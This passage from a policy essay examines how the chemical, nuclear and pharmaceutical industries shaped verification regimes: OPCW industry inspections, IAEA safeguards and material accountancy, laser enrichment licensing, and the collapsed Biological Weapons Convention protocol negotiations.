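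The treaty also has an annex on confidentiality, which is as binding as its main articles, as the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organization. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance, though not once an inspection is under way, which helps with the old worry about inspectors from competitors' countries. A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between governments and the OPCW over leaks. Under the treaty, however, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret this way may find it hard to get compensation.

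The OPCW takes secrecy seriously enough that its annual report still refers to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", at that country's request. But companies now also have to worry about hackers, who might reach declarations from dozens of countries through the OPCW's computers in The Hague, while an inspector sees one plant for a few days. In March 2026, Arias reported that the OPCW had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous October, including an advanced malware campaign of a type that could have exposed confidential information.

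### The American exceptions

After the Senate's vote, Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that applied the treaty to companies. Inspectors first visited a commercial American plant in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. By then, they had been inspecting plants in other countries for some time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act dealt with the constitutional problem that the Office of Technology Assessment had raised in 1993. If a company refuses to admit inspectors, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but the Senate's conditions for ratification require a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection.

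Two other provisions were more controversial. The President may refuse any inspection in the United States that might threaten national security, and samples that inspectors collect there may not leave the country for analysis. The treaty gives no government such a veto. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it.

Amy Smithson and Jonathan Tucker, two American specialists in chemical and biological weapons, criticised these exemptions because other governments could claim them too. If the United States can refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, so can a government that is hiding nerve agent. Supporters of the restrictions were worried about military secrets and about foreign laboratories analysing samples from American companies. Those concerns had some merit, but managed access already addressed much of the problem.

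The ban on exporting samples has probably made little difference to routine inspections, because inspectors usually analyse any samples at the plant. It would matter more in a serious dispute, when other countries would want independent laboratories to confirm the result. The OPCW can use approved laboratories in the United States, but an accuser might not trust an American laboratory to clear an American plant. The President's power to veto challenge inspections is more damaging, because these inspections are the treaty's main way of reaching undeclared sites. No President has yet had to decide whether to use it.

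### What the inspectors find

At the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared a total of 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were large enough for inspection. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. The table below compares these figures and shows how long it would take to visit every facility once at the 2025 rate.

| Class | Facilities open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Years to visit all once |
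|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 130 | 34 |

The thiodiglycol plant can expect inspectors about every five years. An ordinary organic chemicals plant has roughly a 3 percent chance of a visit in any given year, or about 26 percent over a decade, if every plant is equally likely to be chosen. In practice the odds vary. For example, a site already inspected under one class is less likely to be drawn for another. An average of one visit every 34 years puts little burden on a company but is also a weak deterrent.

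The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, but the pandemic cut that to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. It planned 210 for 2026 and hoped to return to 241 in 2027. But in March 2026, Arias warned that the year's plan might not be feasible because of poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries. He had also reported in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that late payments by members had forced the organisation to use up its entire reserve fund that October.

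The inspections find very little. In 2024 they produced no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the country provide more information in its declarations. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors also visited three plants that did not qualify for inspection. Wrongly omitting a plant from a declaration is more worrying, because inspectors will then never visit it.

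The trade figures suggest that there are many such mistakes. When one country exports a large enough amount of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical to another, both are supposed to report it. For 2023, the OPCW found 807 such transfers, and the two countries' figures disagreed in 567 of them, or 70 percent. Most of the discrepancies are probably clerical. Customs offices and companies may classify a mixture differently, or a ship may leave in December and arrive in January. But with so many discrepancies, a real diversion would be easy to miss.

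Many declarations also arrive late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 countries that declared their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026. For 2024, 101 countries had eventually declared. Kuwait's declaration for that year arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. In November 2025, 62 of the treaty's 193 members still had only partial implementing laws or none, so some governments may lack the power to make companies report at all.

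A clean record at declared plants is good evidence that large, well-documented companies are not diverting chemicals on a noticeable scale. It is much weaker evidence about undeclared sites, and the worst known violations have involved governments. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, but left much of it out. After the Assad government fell, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 locations might have been part of the programme. Routine visits to Syrian chemical companies would have done little to find them.

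Challenge inspections exist for this situation, but as of October 2025 no country had ever requested one, and the OPCW cannot start one itself, although it practises them regularly. Governments have preferred gentler methods. In 2025, for example, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the treaty's consultation procedure to ask Sudan about allegations of chemical weapons use. After nearly thirty years without a challenge inspection, the first request would attract a lot of attention, which makes governments even less keen to be the accuser. The threat of one may still deter some cheating, but probably less than the negotiators hoped.

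### The industry's standing role

The chemical industry stayed involved after the negotiations. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), a worldwide federation of trade associations, took over much of the work of the industry forum that grew out of the Canberra conference. Since the mid-2010s it has met OPCW officials in a Chemical Industry Coordination Group to discuss inspections, declarations and changes in technology. The member states make the decisions and hold their own consultations on industry inspections. Companies have no vote, so a company that dislikes a proposal has to persuade its government.

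The industry has supported inspections for chemical weapons more readily than wider tasks for the OPCW. Since the last declared stockpile was destroyed in July 2023, the organisation has had more reason to look for other work, and protecting chemical plants from terrorists and thieves is an obvious candidate. The trade associations have preferred to leave plant safety and security to national regulators and Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, and to use the OPCW as a place to exchange advice. Companies have an interest in this position because it spares them another set of international rules, but they also have a fair argument, since national regulators already inspect plants for safety and know far more about local conditions.

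So far the OPCW has mostly worked on security in the way the industry prefers. It has issued guidelines on moving hazardous chemicals by road and on security at small and medium-sized firms, and it runs seminars on the subject. None of this gives inspectors the right to check a company's site security.

### Newer ways of making chemicals

The inspection system assumes that dangerous production is large and looks like traditional chemistry. Both assumptions have become weaker since 1993.

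The treaty requires plants in the fourth class to declare organic chemicals that they produce "by synthesis", and governments disagree about whether this includes production by microbes or enzymes. The OPCW's scientific advisers have argued that it should. A molecule is equally toxic whether it is made in a reactor or a fermentation tank, and the general purpose criterion applies to both. But counting all biological production would also bring in plants that ferment sugar into fuel alcohol, which are large, numerous and of little use for making nerve agent. If the OPCW added a thousand of them and still made 130 visits a year, the average wait for a plant in this class would rise from 34 years to 42. Exempting low-risk products such as fuel alcohol would avoid most of this increase, if governments could agree on the list. They were still discussing the question in 2024.

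They were also discussing highly active pharmaceutical ingredients. A plant that makes a very potent drug may produce a few hundred kilograms a year, far below the 200-tonne threshold for unlisted organic chemicals, yet a small amount could kill many people. The thresholds made sense for weapons that armies would use by the tonne, but less so for a substance like fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that new technology has made faster, easier and cheaper to produce. In November 2025, Arias told member states that this growing ease of production "poses a threat to the verification regime".

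Lower thresholds would catch more of these plants, but would burden both the companies and the OPCW. Drug manufacturers guard their processes closely, and many have never had an OPCW inspector on site. The OPCW would have to cover the additional plants when its inspectorate has not yet returned to its pre-pandemic number of visits. It would probably do better to choose plants by what their equipment can make and how toxic their products are, including plants that produce very little. Companies would then have to disclose more about their equipment and products, the kind of information they have spent decades trying to protect.

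## The nuclear industry under international safeguards

The nuclear industry grew out of a weapons programme, whereas the chemical industry was already old and mostly private when governments began to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. In about two years from the start of 1942, the United States ran a reactor, separated plutonium from used reactor fuel and enriched uranium to build the atomic bomb. Peaceful uses came after the war. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016, in Harris, ed.), Acton therefore calls nuclear technology a military technology that also has peaceful uses, rather than the reverse.

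Governments worry most about two steps in making nuclear fuel, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7 percent found in nature to the 3 to 5 percent that most reactors need. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 80 percent or more, which the same kind of equipment can produce. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon.

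### From government monopoly to private ownership

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly. The government owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it, and it refused to share the technology even with allies. President Eisenhower reversed this policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, in which he offered nuclear materials and know-how to other countries and proposed creating the IAEA. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed private companies to own and run reactors under a government licence. They still had to lease their fuel from the government, because Congress did not let them own it until 1964.

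Even privately owned nuclear companies relied on governments. The US government paid to develop the light water reactor for submarines, and this is now the most common type of reactor. The US government has since offered loan guarantees for new plants, and Britain has guaranteed the price of electricity from its own. In much of the world the state owns the company, as France owns EDF and Russia owns Rosatom. Urenco, whose centrifuges enrich uranium in several countries, belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities.

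Chemical companies that disliked a draft treaty could send their own experts to Geneva, but nuclear companies were more likely to complain to the ministry that licensed, financed or owned them. The ministry then decided what to tell other governments. The nuclear industry's influence is therefore hard to trace, because a company's argument appears in the record as a national position.

### What West German and Japanese firms feared

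The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but exempted the five nuclear powers. West Germany, Japan and Italy had young nuclear industries that hoped to compete with American and British firms. Goldschmidt (1980), in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, written when he chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, recalled that international inspection was one of the hardest clauses for these countries to accept. They had already given up nuclear weapons, and now they would have to open their civil plants to foreign inspectors when their competitors did not.

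*IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (von Baeckmann, 1988) lists several of the industries' worries. Safeguards would impose costs that American firms did not have to bear. Inspectors might steal industrial secrets or learn contract terms that the parties wanted to keep private.

These fears were reasonable, given the powers the IAEA already had on paper. Its founding treaty, reproduced in *Safeguards Related Articles from the Statute of International Atomic Energy Agency*, gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" they need, and to anyone who works with safeguarded material. The agency could also examine a plant's design and approve or reject it. Governments had accepted such terms in return for foreign help with a particular reactor. The NPT would extend inspection to everything, including plants a country had designed and paid for itself.

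The members of Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear community, wanted the IAEA to accept Euratom's inspections in place of its own. The Soviet Union refused, because its main aim in the negotiations was to have outsiders check West Germany, and it thought Euratom would let the Germans partly inspect themselves. In the end the IAEA treated Euratom's system like a national one, whose findings IAEA inspectors would verify.

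### The model agreement of 1971

The NPT left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. In April 1970 the agency's board set up a committee to draft a model agreement. Several industrial countries that had signed the treaty would not ratify it until they saw an acceptable text. After 82 sessions, the committee produced a document known by its filing number, INFCIRC/153.

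Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a collection of accounts by five of the negotiators, explained what the industrial countries had obtained. As West Germany's representative in Vienna, he was particularly pleased with the guarantees against "undue interference" in industry and research:

- Inspectors would normally go only to strategic points, which the government and the IAEA would choose together. These are the places where nuclear material can be measured as it passes, such as the entrance to a process area, the exit and the store.
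- The government would give the IAEA only the minimum of information necessary for safeguards, and the agency had to keep commercial and industrial secrets confidential.
- The agreement capped the amount of inspection at each plant. The actual amount would depend partly on how good the country's own accounting system was.
- The IAEA needed the government's consent to each inspector it assigned.

Suppose a West German firm has invented a better way to press plutonium into fuel pellets. Under the 1971 rules, inspectors can check whether any plutonium is missing by measuring the powder that enters the pressing room and the pellets that leave it. If the amounts match, they have little reason to watch the press, so the firm can keep its method secret.

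Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who attended many of the sessions, described almost exactly this arrangement in his contribution to the collection. He wrote that safeguards should divide the industry into blocks and leave normal work and proprietary information inside each block undisturbed. He thought the agency should rely heavily on each country's own accounts and on statistics, and treat inspectors' visits as only one tool among several. He suspected that occasional human observation might not be the most reliable of these tools.

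Governments can refuse individual inspectors under nuclear safeguards, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This right reassured firms that worried about spies from rival countries, but a government can also use it to keep out inspectors who are too effective. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and the agency could do little except protest.

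### The American and British offers

Limits on inspectors did not settle the complaint about unequal treatment. On 2 December 1967, while the treaty was still being negotiated, President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar promise two days later. Under these promises, American and British firms would run the same risk of espionage as their German and Japanese competitors.

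Goldschmidt was unimpressed by the offer because the governments making it would decide which plants to exempt. He compared these governments to a traveller who may choose which suitcase to open for customs. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much money on inspections with no practical value.

The American agreement came into force in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. France and the Soviet Union later made narrower offers, although the Soviet Union had said in the 1960s that it would never do so. In 1986 the IAEA spent about 900 man-days inspecting plants in these four countries and about 7,400 in countries without nuclear weapons. In the United States, it inspected one fuel factory and two of the country's roughly 100 power reactors.

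The early discussions had assumed much more inspection, between a fifth and a third of what full safeguards would have required. According to von Baeckmann, the IAEA never reached that level. The agency was short of money, and a government that already has nuclear weapons gains little by taking plutonium from a power company. The IAEA therefore gave some preference to advanced plants and to those sensitive in international competition, where an exemption would have annoyed foreign firms most.

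This modest equality did not last. Acton found that from 1994 the IAEA's inspections in the United States covered only stores of material left over from the weapons programme, and that by 2016 it had just one American site under safeguards, a vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. By then the offer had almost no practical effect on American power companies.

It had nevertheless served its main purpose. Von Baeckmann had no doubt that the offers helped persuade other countries to accept safeguards, and West Germany referred to them when it signed the NPT. The inspections also had some technical benefits. At a British enrichment plant, for example, the IAEA developed a way to tell from outside a pipe whether the gas inside was highly enriched. But the German and Japanese firms that had asked for equal burdens were promised equality, and the inspections still fell overwhelmingly on them.

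### Who keeps the books

Safeguards rest on a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy. It works because plutonium and uranium do not vanish. Outside a reactor, where one element turns into another, whatever enters a plant must either leave it or still be there. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and calculate a balance for each one over a period, usually a year:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

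MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". With perfect measurements and no losses it would be zero.

Take a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year. It starts the year with 60 kg, receives 800, ships 790 and has 62 left at the end. The balance is 60 + 800 − 790 − 62, so 8 kg is missing. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, meaning roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. (Some experts think a beginner could manage with less.)

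But nobody can measure plutonium perfectly. Scales drift, samples differ from the rest of the batch, and powder sticks to the inside of equipment. If these errors add up to an uncertainty of 1 percent of the year's throughput, the uncertainty is also 8 kg. The apparent shortage may be a bomb's worth of stolen plutonium or an ordinary measurement error. A balance of zero would not rule out a loss either, since an error of 8 kg in the other direction could hide one.

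The need to limit false alarms makes the problem worse. If the 8 kg is one standard deviation, and inspectors will tolerate one false alarm in 20 years at a plant where nothing is missing, they must ignore any apparent loss below about 13 kg. A real loss of 8 kg would then raise the alarm only about a quarter of the time. A thief would have to take about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities, before the chance of detection reached 95 percent. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95 percent probability would require a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.3 percent of throughput.

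The problem also grows with the size of the plant. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and 1 percent of that is ten significant quantities.

More frequent stocktaking makes large losses easier to detect. If the smaller plant closes its books every month, it handles about 67 kg between counts, and 1 percent of that is less than 1 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would be obvious. Somebody who took 700 grams a month could still go undetected, especially if a badly calibrated instrument caused the same error every time. Each full count may also require the company to stop production and empty its equipment. Inspectors therefore add seals and cameras, which can show that nobody opened a container between counts.

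The company produces nearly all the numbers in these sums. Its staff weigh the containers, analyse the samples and keep the ledgers. The company reports to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then audit the result by comparing the ledgers with the reports, counting containers and measuring some of them independently. If a store holds 100 cans and somebody has emptied five, inspectors who test 20 at random have a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. Acton notes that inspectors can therefore offer only statistical confidence that nothing is missing.

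The system thus relies on companies to keep honest and accurate records, and on national authorities to make sure they do. Some authorities are weak. In 2004 Egypt's authority reportedly had to tell the IAEA that it lacked the power to control all the nuclear material in the country. A leaked IAEA document showed that 71 countries routinely missed reporting deadlines in 2012.

### What the Additional Protocol added

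Inspectors can tell from a plant's accounts that material has left it, but only if the plant has been declared. The 1971 agreement gave the IAEA the legal right to look for secret plants but few means of finding them. Acton thinks its drafters probably assumed that making bomb material was too big an operation to hide. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been hiding such an operation, and that Western companies had supplied parts for its centrifuges.

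The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries can choose whether to adopt it. In those that do, it affects companies that the older rules barely covered. A company that makes rotor tubes for centrifuges may never handle uranium, but its government must report where it operates and how much it produces. Governments must also report exports of listed equipment and certain research on the fuel cycle, even when the research involves no nuclear material.

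Owners of nuclear sites have to describe every building, including the workshops and canteens. Inspectors can ask to enter any of them at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection. They are no longer limited to the strategic points of 1971. In return, a government can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, the same compromise that negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had adopted a few years earlier.

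In the nuclear industry, managed access protects against weapons proliferation as well as commercial loss. The drawings of a good centrifuge would help both a rival firm and a government that wants a bomb, so an inspector who saw too much could become a risk on both counts. Urenco supplies its centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", so that even the operators do not learn the classified details.

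Many governments have not accepted the protocol's extra scrutiny. By 2014 it was in force in 118 of the NPT's 184 members without nuclear weapons. The United States has adopted it with an exemption for national security. In November 2026 the head of the IAEA called the inspection terms of a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory", although they do not include the protocol, according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (nuclear-news, 2026). Under the deal, American firms could sell reactors to a country whose own equipment makers would not be covered by the protocol's reports.

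The list of equipment that governments must report is also hard to keep current. The IAEA's board can amend the list without asking every country to ratify the change, but as of 2016 it had not considered a proposal to do so.

### Reactor start-ups

Private start-ups have recently entered an industry long dominated by utilities and state companies. In *The Microreactor Miracle Meets a Morphing AI-Nuclear Future*, Luongo (2026) reports that four American firms had test versions of very small reactors running by 4 July 2026, the Trump administration's deadline. He expects commercial use of these reactors to be years away.

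A start-up's safeguards obligations depend mostly on where it builds. In a country without nuclear weapons, a private reactor comes under the same IAEA safeguards as a state-owned one. In the United States, the company must keep accounts for American regulators, but the IAEA inspects only if it selects the plant under Johnson's offer, which is unlikely. If the company sells a reactor to a country such as Poland, the IAEA will inspect it there, and the plant will need space for the inspectors' cameras.

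Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, urges companies to plan for safeguards early. She evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, which encourages "safeguards by design", where engineers consider inspectors' needs before finalising a plant's design. Adding a camera mount or a measuring point costs much less at the drawing stage than once the building is radioactive. The argument is sound for any company that hopes to export, though the agency has an obvious interest in making its own work easier.

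For some new reactor designs, it is more than a matter of convenience. In a conventional reactor, the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers, and inspectors can count them. Many molten salt reactors instead dissolve the fuel in a hot liquid that circulates through the plant. The operator has to estimate the amount of nuclear material from the liquid's volume and its composition, which changes as the reactor runs. These power stations have the same measurement problem as the 800 kg plant.

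Copenhagen Atomics, a Danish start-up developing a molten salt reactor, signed a cooperation agreement directly with the IAEA in December 2026. World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen Atomics, IAEA agree molten salt reactor cooperation* (2026) reports that the company will contribute to training, join expert missions and technical meetings, and share some non-proprietary data from its tests. The agreement gives IAEA staff an early look at an unfamiliar technology and gives a small company direct contact with the agency. It is not a safeguards agreement, which only governments and bodies such as Euratom conclude.

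The IAEA also included a training day for designers and an "Industry Night" in the programme for its November 2026 safeguards symposium. At a training day, a reactor designer mostly learns how to make a reactor comply with existing rules, whereas chemical firms used their trial inspections to change rules that governments had not yet agreed.

### The laser enrichment plant

Some nuclear technologies raise the question, before any inspection, of whether a company should commercialise them at all. Today's enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235. Laser enrichment instead shines precisely tuned light on the gas. The light affects molecules containing uranium-235 more than the others, which makes them easier to separate.

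For decades laser enrichment looked like a commercial failure. USEC, a company the US government created to run its enrichment business, abandoned the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 it dropped a partnership with Silex Systems, an Australian company with its own laser process. General Electric bought the rights to the Silex process in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied for a licence to build a commercial plant in North Carolina in 2009.

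A successful laser enrichment plant should be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less electricity. These advantages could help reactor owners, but they could also help someone make bomb material in secret. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a plant smaller than a basketball court could make about 30 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. Satellites would have trouble finding such a plant. *SILEX*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the lasers and optics have many ordinary uses, so suspicious orders would be harder to spot than orders for centrifuge parts. Both papers acknowledge that the technology is very difficult to build, which rules out terrorists and probably many governments.

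Commercial success in America might encourage other countries to try. But if the United States refused a licence, Silex might take the process elsewhere. Acton does not think the right answer was obvious, but he objects that the US government never tried to find it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, checked whether the company could protect classified information and regarded wider proliferation questions as somebody else's job. The rest of the executive branch did not address them, and Congress as a whole showed little interest. The NRC granted the licence in September 2012.

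GE Hitachi commissioned its own assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The company neither published it nor submitted it to the NRC.

In November 2010 the American Physical Society (APS), the main association of American physicists, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require a proliferation assessment from every company that wanted to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Nearly 2,400 people wrote in support, according to the society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013). The commission refused, arguing in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that a company has no access to intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and could not produce a useful assessment. It also said that proliferation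 policy belonged to the President and Congress, and that the State Department had already assessed the Silex process in 1999, before Australia transferred it to the United States.

The NRC was right that a company is badly placed to judge what Iran or North Korea might do with lasers. A company also has an incentive to conclude that its own product is safe, as GE Hitachi's seven-page assessment suggests. These are good reasons to give the job to a government department, but none had done it. Acton points out that the 1999 assessment dealt with moving the technology from Australia to the United States, which is a much easier question than what would happen if the technology became profitable. The NRC probably had the legal power to ask for more. The Congressional Research Service had concluded in 2012 that the NRC could reasonably require such assessments.

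The commission told its staff to periodically review whether its rules could meet "new proliferation challenges" from technologies it had not licensed before (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

Low uranium prices then stalled the North Carolina plant, which no regulator had tried to stop. Since 2021 Silex has owned 51 percent of the licensed company, Global Laser Enrichment, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco has owned the rest. Global Laser Enrichment now plans to build in Paducah, Kentucky, where it would recover usable uranium from government waste stockpiles.

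The NRC has licensed this plant too, after a 16-month review, about half the time such reviews used to take. *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the review covered safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and that the owners have not yet made a final decision to build. After the company demonstrated the technology on a large scale in 2025, CSIS was still calling for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risk, and said that much of the debate relied on outdated studies of earlier laser experiments.

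### How much influence the industry had

There is a strong case that companies played a limited role in safeguards. Governments created the technology, own much of the industry and negotiated every safeguards agreement. Johnson made his offer because he wanted a treaty, even though it would have exposed American companies to espionage that benefited their foreign competitors. Some of the industry's advocates have preferred to avoid the subject. *Nuclear Industry and Strengthened Safeguards* (Perkovich and Acton, 2010) criticised them for treating nuclear power as a business separate from proliferation, and warned that a nuclear crisis in any country would reduce sales worldwide.

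But the 1971 agreement is hard to explain without the industry's influence. Its main protections closely match the complaints of German and Japanese firms, and an employee of a Japanese power company took part in the talks. These firms had leverage because their governments could withhold ratification. West Germany ratified the NPT only in 1975, and Japan only in 1976.

But the companies' governments had their own reasons to want the same protections. They disliked foreign inspectors because they valued sovereignty and national pride, and would probably have demanded strict limits even if every company had kept quiet. Ungerer himself described the guarantees in terms of sovereignty. The chemical negotiations are a better test of industry influence, because in 1991 the industry and the US government wanted different things and the government won. The 1971 talks show no similar disagreement,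 so the industry's separate contribution can't be measured. Companies probably contributed most to the technical details, such as where to measure material and what to leave alone, since a diplomat would have had little idea how to divide a fuel factory into blocks.

Commercial arguments have also lasted longer than the firms that first made them. Governments that oppose stronger safeguards still cite trade secrets and the need to keep plants running smoothly, although Acton more often hears the complaint that the nuclear powers have failed to disarm.

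Imai noticed at the time that the committee had left much to later, more detailed arrangements. These include a document for each plant that sets out where inspectors will measure and which records they will see. The government and the IAEA negotiate this document, but they have to rely on the operator to explain how the plant works.

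## Drug companies and the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ weapons completely, but it gives nobody the job of checking that countries comply. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the Council has never ordered one.

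The Soviet Union had refused for decades to admit foreign weapons inspectors, and Western governments did not insist on them this time. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues recalled in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (August 2000) that many countries thought biological weapons had little military use. The United States had also renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up nothing new in exchange for a promise it could not check.

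The promise did not stop the Soviet Union or Iraq. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Iraq, which had signed the treaty in 1972, filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War. From 1987 the treaty's members were supposed to exchange information every year about relevant laboratories and activities, but a government could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

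### From expert study to draft protocol

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically feasible. By September 1993 the group had identified 21 possible measures, both on-site and remote, and cautiously concluded that some would strengthen the treaty. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports from the treaty's meetings in Geneva, the members have not examined the science as thoroughly since.

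The experts could not rely on accounts of material, as nuclear inspectors do, because bacteria multiply and die. A company can fill a tank with bacteria grown from one frozen vial and then sterilise it, leaving very little trace in the accounts. The amounts needed for a weapon are also small. Tucker (1998) explained in *Strengthening the BWC* that sarin or mustard agent matters in a war only by the tonne, whereas a few kilograms of dried anthrax could make an effective weapon.

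The equipment isn't clear evidence of a weapons programme either, because much of it is also used to make vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yoghurt. A company producing a vaccine against botulinum toxin first makes the toxin in quantity and neutralises it late in the process. An inspector who arrived before that step would find a large, legal stock of one of the most poisonous substances known.

In September 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Diplomats from more than 50 countries began meeting in Geneva in January 1995, and the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth led most of the talks. By September 1997 their draft was 253 pages long, with square brackets around every disputed phrase.

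Under the draft, each government would annually declare its biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and other sites well suited to weapons work. Industrialised countries wanted criteria that left out most of their drug factories. Developing countries did not want to end up declaring more than their share.

Inspectors would then visit some declared sites without alleging wrongdoing. Random visits would check whether declarations were accurate and discourage governments from misusing declared plants. Clarification visits would address a specific gap or oddity in a declaration. Most European countries, along with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, wanted both kinds. The United States and Japan opposed random visits, and so did Russia, which was trying to avoid intrusive inspections altogether.

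Almost everybody accepted that there should be challenge investigations when one government accused another of a violation, but they argued about who should be able to stop one. The negotiators copied managed access, the procedure for conducting inspections, almost unchanged from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The Russian visit to Pfizer

By the time the Ad Hoc Group met, one American drug company had already received foreign weapons inspectors. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the treaty. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its non-military biological sites to visits. The visitors could go anywhere, take samples, interview staff and make video recordings, provided they respected proprietary information. After the first visits to Russia, the Russians would make comparable visits to sites in the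 other two countries.

In February 1994 a Russian team used this right to visit Pfizer, including the Vigo plant near Terre Haute, Indiana. The US Army had built the plant during the Second World War to produce anthrax for bombs. The war ended before the plant made any, and Pfizer later took it over to make antibiotics. Pfizer had to receive Russian inspectors under a deal the US government had made, because of the Army's plans for the plant fifty years earlier.

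Russian officials reportedly claimed afterwards that the old plant was evidence that the United States could still make biological weapons. The claim was far-fetched, but it was the kind a drug company would fear, because customers may come to associate Pfizer with anthrax without ever learning whether the claim was true. The industry took the episode as a warning that even a visit not prompted by an accusation could lead to one.

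The visit was a rather misleading guide to the protocol, because the 1992 terms gave visitors far more access than the Ad Hoc Group was considering. The Russians also had an unusual motive to find something, since the Americans and British were accusing them of running an illegal programme at the time. But inspectors under the protocol could realistically have had political motives too, and no managed-access rule could have stopped a government from making a false claim once its inspectors got home.

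### PhRMA's terms

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the largest US drug companies, settled its position two years later. On 16 May 1996 its executive committee endorsed the goals of the BWC and agreed that a protocol could help. It also listed its concerns about trade secrets, burdensome regulations and the harm a false accusation could do to a company's reputation.

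In a white paper, PhRMA said that inspectors should enter a company's plant only for a challenge investigation, and that the company should have the final say on what was proprietary. It argued that visits to declared sites were unlikely to catch or deter anyone and would expose companies to extra expense, lost trade secrets and bad publicity. By 2000 PhRMA also supported annual declarations, but it still opposed random and clarification visits.

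PhRMA's voting rule would have made even challenge investigations rare. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council needs a three-quarters vote to stop a challenge inspection, and PhRMA wanted a biological council to need one to start an investigation. If the biological council had 41 members, like the chemical one, any 11 governments could have prevented an investigation by withholding their support, whereas under the chemical rule 11 can ensure that an inspection takes place by declining to block it. In 1998 the US government proposed a compromise that would have required a simple majority in favour.

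According to Tucker, the industry assumed that no council would ever find probable cause to investigate a legitimate drug plant. PhRMA's support for challenge investigations was therefore a smaller concession than it sounded, since its members expected to face only the other kinds of inspection, which it opposed. This doesn't make its arguments wrong.

Clarification visits were harder for PhRMA to oppose, because the government requesting one would at least have a reason. Gillian Woollett, who handled the subject for the association, argued that an unfounded suspicion could still seriously damage a company's reputation, so a government should have to show a legitimate case first. PhRMA also feared that hostile governments would request visits to harass American companies, perhaps in retaliation for a challenge investigation in their own countries.

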